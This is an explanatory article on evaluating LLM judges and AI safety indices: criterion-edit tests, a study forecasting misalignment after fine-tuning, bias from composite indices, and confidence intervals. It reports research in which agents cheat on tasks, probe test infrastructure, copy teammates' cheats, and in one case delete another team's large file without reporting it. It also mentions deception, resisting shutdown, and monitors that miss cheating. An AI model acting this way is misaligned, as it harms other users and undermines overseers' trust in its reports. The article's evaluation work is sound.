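The most direct test is to edit a response so that it changes on only one criterion. For example, an evaluator could take a helpful, accurate answer and add a sentence that reveals a private person's home address. The judge would then score both versions on privacy, accuracy and clarity in separate calls, and give an overall verdict in another call.

| Scores that fall after the privacy edit | Likely explanation |
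|---|---|
| Privacy and the verdict | Privacy affects the verdict, with no sign of halo |
| Privacy, accuracy, clarity and the verdict | The edit lowered a general impression |
| Privacy only | Privacy has little or no effect on the verdict |
| The verdict only | The verdict responds to something the privacy score misses |
| None | The judge did not register the edit |

How far each score falls also matters. The evaluator would need many edits, and people would have to check that each one doesn't affect the other criteria.

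*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) tried part of this experiment by making edits aimed at single criteria and rescoring the texts with GPT-3.5. Most edits that introduced bad grammar or contradictions lowered the relevant scores by more than 2 points. Edits that harmed coherence or informativeness changed scores by less than 0.2, although people thought those edits should matter.

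*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) also recorded an overall rating. It edited research papers to weaken their contribution, soundness or presentation, then had a language model review them. Exaggerating a paper's novelty was meant to lower its contribution score, but it lowered all the scores by only 0.01 to 0.04, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Because the contribution score barely changed, the edit could not show whether that score affects the overall rating.

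Such insensitivity may be common. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested judges with small edits, only some of which should change a verdict. Judges that reliably ignored the irrelevant edits scored 0.945 on ignoring them but only 0.319 on responding to the relevant ones. A judge like this could appear free of halo because its scores rarely change.

The most carefully checked edits come from Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*. They had a language model make 104 altered versions of 26 good English essays and short answers, with each version damaged on one criterion, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Two trained raters compared each version with the original and, working separately, both identified the damaged criterion every time. But the raters knew that only one criterion was the target, so their correct answers don't prove that nothing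 else had changed.

Huang and colleagues used these pairs to study the internal activity of 25 language models. For each criterion, they subtracted a model's average activity on the damaged texts from its average on the originals, then added the difference back while the model gave a damaged text an overall score. If grammar influenced the score separately, the grammar adjustment should have raised the score of a text with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary adjustment did. On average, the matching adjustment raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a non-matching one, or 1.7 percent of its effect. Among the seven models that agreed best with human raters, the figure was 1.9 percent.

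That is close to what the impression model predicts, which is that one shared influence affects the score under several names. But Huang and colleagues tested models without chat training, none larger than about 10 billion parameters, and most agreed only modestly with human raters. They also measured only the overall score, so they could not tell whether damaging the grammar would have lowered a separate vocabulary score.

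If a judge writes its criterion scores before its verdict, even an ideal set of edits to the response can't show whether the verdict depends on the written scores or directly on the response. A privacy edit could lower both the privacy score and the verdict in either case. To distinguish the two, an evaluator who controls the judge's output could leave the response unchanged, change the written privacy score from 8 to 3, and let the judge continue to its verdict. The verdict would stay the same in the worked model, but it would fall by one point if the judge averaged its five scores.

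## What evidence could show which factors drive safety

Changing a judge's written privacy score can show what affects its verdict, but the verdict may still have little to do with how an AI system behaves in use. The same is true of computed totals. To connect either one to the system's behavior, an evaluator needs an *outside outcome*, a measure of safety collected independently of the subscores, or an *intervention*, which changes one factor and measures the result.

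Showing that a score predicts harm doesn't show that raising the score would reduce it. Suppose an evaluator finds that models with high scores for sociopolitical harm resistance help fewer propagandists in real use. Someone choosing between models could rely on that finding, but a developer deciding what to train for could not, because companies that do well on the benchmark may also monitor their users more closely, and that monitoring may be keeping propagandists away. The developer would need to raise the score without changing the monitoring and see whether the harm falls.

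### A regression that could have failed

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from a model's training data whether the model would start to misbehave. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and a narrow flaw in that dataset can make the model misbehave much more broadly. The study covers 17 models and 32 datasets, but not every pairing of them. Some datasets had a deliberate flaw, such as business advice that flattered the user. Others contained harmless questions and answers, or real conversations with varying numbers of bad examples mixed in.

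Chen and colleagues measured the outcome separately, for 16 kinds of misbehaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. For each kind, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and sampled 20 answers per question before and after fine-tuning. They counted a misbehaviour as emerging if the model chose the misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than fine-tuning on harmless data would normally cause in that model.

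They then predicted emergence with a logistic regression on four features:

- how often that kind of misbehaviour had emerged across the training cases;
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards it, as rated by language models that read the data;
- the dataset's highest such rating for any of the 16 kinds;
- how often the model had chosen the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

The regression has a McFadden R-squared of 0.26 on 2,336 cases, 574 of which had emerged. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on 426 new cases, which combined five stronger models with nine datasets, none of which the regression had seen. The AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The method could have failed this test, since 17 leading language models that made the same forecasts directly had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.65.

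The regression still has some overlap between its predictors and its outcome. The first feature is an average that includes each case's own outcome, but there are about 146 cases for each kind of misbehaviour, so a case makes up less than 1 percent of its own predictor. This overlap disappears in the new cases. The fourth feature has the same problem that stroke researchers faced, because the outcome is an increase over the starting rate and the starting rate is also a predictor. Chen and colleagues call the resulting negative relationship "largely mechanical". The problem matters little here, since dropping the feature lowers the AUC on the new cases only from 0.797 to 0.782.

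Even a regression like this doesn't show which feature drives misalignment. The two dataset ratings correlate at 0.97, and the regression gives the rating for the specific misbehaviour a negative coefficient, which would mean that a dataset pushing towards deception makes deception less likely. Used alone, the same rating predicts more misbehaviour. Dropping either rating slightly improves the forecasts for new cases, while dropping both lowers the AUC to 0.736. Reading the dataset therefore clearly helps predict misbehaviour, but the coefficients can't show how much each rating contributes.

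### What an R-squared of 0.26 means

McFadden's R-squared is a measure for outcomes that either happen or don't. It uses the *log-likelihood*, which is the sum, over all cases, of the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened:

McFadden's R-squared = 1 − (log-likelihood with the predictors) / (log-likelihood without them).

Without predictors, the best forecast gives every case the overall rate, 574 out of 2,336, or 24.6 percent. Its log-likelihood is 574 × ln 0.246 + 1,762 × ln 0.754, or about −1,300. An R-squared of 0.26 means the four features raise the log-likelihood to about −960. The typical probability given to the actual result (the geometric mean) rises from 0.57 to 0.66.

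Ordinary R-squared uses squared errors instead of logarithms, so it gives a different figure for the same forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all cases a 10 percent chance and the other half a 90 percent chance, and both probabilities turn out to be accurate. The ordinary R-squared is 0.64 and McFadden's is 0.53. Comparing 0.26 with the 0.99 of a circular regression therefore doesn't show that one explains about a quarter as much as the other.

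For the new cases, the forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.134. Predicting the average rate of 22.3 percent for every case would give an error of 0.173, so the ordinary R-squared is about 0.23.

That is a modest fit, but it is more informative than a circular regression's 0.99 because no formula guaranteed it. If the four features had been unrelated to misalignment, McFadden's R-squared would have been close to zero. Chen and colleagues put the probability of a fit this good by chance below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. That figure assumes the cases are independent, although many share a model or a dataset. When they allowed for shared datasets, the first and third features remained highly significant, but the starting rate did not.

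The outcome has its own weakness, which is that choosing a misaligned answer in a quiz isn't the same as misbehaving in a conversation.

### Changing one factor

Each fine-tuning run is an intervention, since the researchers chose the dataset and tested the same model before and after. The runs therefore show that some datasets cause more misaligned answers. They don't show which property of a dataset has this effect, because highly rated datasets may differ from the others in many ways.

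Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to guide a classifier that removed suspect examples from 1,000 real conversations, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. They compared this with no filtering, random deletion of half the conversations, and the same classifier without forecasts. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased least with forecast-guided filtering in all four models, with a tie in one. But the results were mixed when compared with random deletion of the same number of examples.

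An audit of GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations was also inconclusive. The model's misalignment score rose by 0.09 with forecast-guided filtering and by 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped. A developer could reasonably use the forecasts as a warning, but has little evidence yet that acting on them makes a model behave better.

Vaid (2026) intervened on behaviour more directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents, which tested whether seeing a teammate cheat makes an agent cheat. Some experiments changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Vaid also gave agents a new problem with no record of anyone else's work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Because Vaid controlled what the agents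 saw, the difference is evidence that exposure causes cheating. A survey of agents already at work could not rule out that dishonest agents end up in the same teams.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, but with only 23 tasks per prompt, a small rise in one model could be chance.

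The models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for solutions less and probing the test's infrastructure more. An index that measured cheating only by web searches would have overstated the improvement. Even a well-run intervention therefore needs an outcome measure broad enough to detect the harm if it takes another form.

### Judges and indices against separate measures

Learned evaluators can be tested in the same way. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (ICLR 2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues built a large benchmark from standardised tests to check whether LLM judges prefer answers from models that perform better on concrete measures. The judges' preferences did not correlate with the benchmark's measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. The judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety.

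A learned evaluator can apply its criteria consistently and still prefer models that are no safer, which is a serious problem for the view that such evaluators escape circularity. The R-squared of 0.998 for GPT-4o-mini's final ranking in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* does not rule out this possibility.

The lack of correlation may not hold for every set of models. In Ren and colleagues' data, scores on MT-Bench, which also relies on an LLM judge, rose with general capability. Their sample mixed small and large models, and a judge can easily tell a very weak model from a strong one but has more trouble distinguishing models of similar ability, where style may affect its scores more.

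It is an open question whether any published safety index predicts separately measured behaviour. An index could be tested against Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The cheating rates include such behaviour, as well as tampering with the scoring.

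InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates for several more models. The table lists some of the tracker's results next to the overall scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The index came out before the tracker, so the experts can't have used these rates in their grades.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests |
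|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google DeepMind, the index and the cheating rates put five of the six pairs of companies in the same order. A random ordering of four companies would do at least as well one time in six. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, they match on four pairs, and a random ordering would do at least as well three times in eight. The spread among Google's own models is also wider than the gap between most companies, and a single company score can't predict that spread.

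A proper test would use many more models and specify the comparison in advance. It would also need to account for errors in measuring the outcome. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If the monitor misses a larger share of the cheating by some models than by others, those models could look safer than they are.

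User reports come closer to real harm but are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them and rated the damage as negligible in 41 percent and severe in 3 percent. Nobody has verified the events. A popular model will also attract more complaints than an obscure one that behaves equally badly, so an evaluator would need to know how much people use each model.

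### Why a good outcome does not rescue a composite predictor

Suppose an evaluator does have a reliable record of the harm each AI system causes, and regresses it on a safety index and a measure of capability. Nothing about this regression is circular. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, nevertheless show that its coefficients can be wrong, including the coefficient for capability. They start from

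y = α + βx* + γw + ε,

where y is the outcome, x* is the quality that the index is supposed to measure, w is another predictor and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. They assume that this regression would give the right β and γ if the analyst could observe x*. In practice the analyst has to replace x* with an index, a weighted sum of subscores.

Their result covers two kinds of index. For a reflective index, they assume that each subscore equals x* plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else in the regression. For a formative index, x* is a weighted sum of components, some of which the analyst may not have. They also assume that x* affects the outcome and that the subscores don't completely determine w.

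Under these assumptions, no choice of weights can guarantee correct estimates of both β and γ, however much data the analyst collects. Both estimates can be correct only if w does not help predict x* once the subscores are known, or if the index's errors offset x* in an exact proportion. Random assignment of w could meet the first condition. Millimet and Paloyo consider the second generally incompatible with a weighted sum, so they call the theorem a near-impossibility result.

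A worked example shows how the error arises. Let x* be how carefully a developer built a system and w its capability, both with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Greater care reduces harm, with β = −1, and capability has no effect of its own, so γ = 0. The index averages three subscores, each equal to care plus an independent error with a variance of 1.5. In a very large sample, the regression gives these coefficients:

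| Predictor | True effect | With the index | With the index multiplied by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Capability | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Capability appears to make systems safer because the index measures care imperfectly, and capability provides some of the information about care that the index misses. Rescaling the index corrects the coefficient for care but leaves the false effect of capability unchanged.

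The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the error can still be small. With 30 such subscores instead of three, the false effect would shrink to −0.03. It would shrink this much only if the subscores' errors are independent, and they won't be if the same judge scores every benchmark. In Millimet and Paloyo's simulations, analysts using an average of three standardised scores as the index would have found a nonexistent effect of w in up to 81 percent of samples, compared with about 5 percent for a correct test.

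They also used real data to test whether a community's health is related to how its vote changed. The data cover 20 measures of health in 429 American congressional districts, and the change in each district's Republican share of the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024. They combined seven sets of measures with six statistical methods, and controlled for education and income each time. The table shows two of the methods' estimates of the change in vote share, in percentage points, when health is one standard deviation worse. *Partial least squares* gives more weight to measures that track the outcome.

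| Measures in the health index | Average of standardised measures | Partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Five on access to care and social conditions | +1.65 | +2.05 |
| Seven on habits and physical risk factors | +0.95 | +1.94 |
| Four on blood pressure, distress and difficulty living independently | −0.69 | +1.06 |
| Four on death rates | −1.00 | −1.16 |
| All 20 | +0.47 | +2.12 |

All of these estimates except −0.69 and +0.47 are statistically significant. Across all the methods, they range from about −1.3 to +2.3, while the average district moved by 2.8 points. A researcher could have published any of these indices without raising suspicion, and some would have led to opposite conclusions. Partial least squares gives large estimates that mostly agree, but it uses the outcome to build the predictor, and in the simulations it found effects that didn't exist in at least a quarter of samples.

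The choice of measures affects the estimates more than the choice of method. This may be partly because poor access to care and high death rates relate to voting in different ways. If so, health has no single effect on voting, and combining the measures hides this. The same could easily be true of honesty and resistance to misuse in a safety index.

In a less fragile case, Millimet and Paloyo repeated a 2015 study of overconfidence and political views with different indices, and the direction of the main results stayed the same. Entering the components separately also showed which ones mattered. Radio news, for example, had a clear association with conservative views, while television news did not. An evaluator with enough systems could enter safety subscores separately in the same way.

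The theorem also doesn't apply if the index defines the quantity of interest. If an evaluator asks only whether EuroSafeAI's total predicts harmful incidents, x* is the total itself. The answer to that question couldn't support a broader claim about the effect of safety.

### How uncertain a total is

Measurement error also matters to someone who just wants to know whether a system passes. EuroSafeAI gives a B to totals from 65 to 79, so V4 Flash's 71 is a secure B only if the total is accurate to within about six points. Publishers often print totals without a margin of error. Calculating one takes care because the errors in the subscores are often related. If a test sample happens to contain easy cases, several subscores can rise together.

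Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, work out how to allow for this. Their score combines measures of a model's accuracy, its robustness and how far its predictions depend on particular inputs. They resample the test cases 2,000 times, recompute all three measures on each resample and record how the measures vary together. For a plain mean of p equally uncertain subscores whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

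correct width of the interval / width assuming independence = √[1 + (p − 1)ρ].

With three subscores and a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval is 1.26 times as wide as the one an analyst would report by assuming independence, so the reported interval would be 21 percent too narrow.

In one example from Sokolov and colleagues, an AI agent's action goes through two checks, one before it and one after. They simulated 1,000 such episodes and tested the models behind the checks on 300 of them. The two checks scored 0.937 and 0.862, which multiply to 0.808, with a 95 percent interval from 0.768 to 0.847. Under their proposed rule, a system passes if its whole interval is above the required score, fails if the whole interval is below it, and remains undecided otherwise. This system would pass if the required score were 0.75 but be undecided if it were 0.80, although 0.808 is higher than both.

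Treating the two checks as independent makes the interval 11.0 percent too narrow. At a threshold of 0.77, the system would then pass when the result should be undecided. In another example, where both parts of the score used the same 300 credit records, the interval was 23.6 percent too narrow. When Sokolov and colleagues scored single models on the credit data, however, assuming independence mostly made the intervals slightly too wide, by up to about 3 percent.

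These intervals account only for chance variation in which test cases were chosen. Running more cases would narrow them, but a very precise total can still predict poorly how much harm a system will do.

### A check for readers of a scorecard

A reader who sees a claim that some factor drives AI safety can ask five questions, in this order:

1. How did the publisher form the total? If a formula computed it from the subscores, a high R-squared is no evidence about what makes systems safe. If a judge gave it directly, look for an experiment that changed one criterion at a time.
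2. Which of the predictors does the total contain? Look beyond the named subscores for ingredients such as a refusal rate that feeds into one of them.
3. Who produced each score? If one judge or panel produced them all, a general impression or a shared error may explain why they agree.
4. How many systems did the publisher score? Compare the number with the count of predictors, since even random predictors can closely fit a handful of systems. Check for a margin of error too.
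5. What outside outcome did the analyst use? It should come from separate tests or from real use. Before accepting that a factor causes safety, look for an intervention that changed that factor and measured the outcome again.
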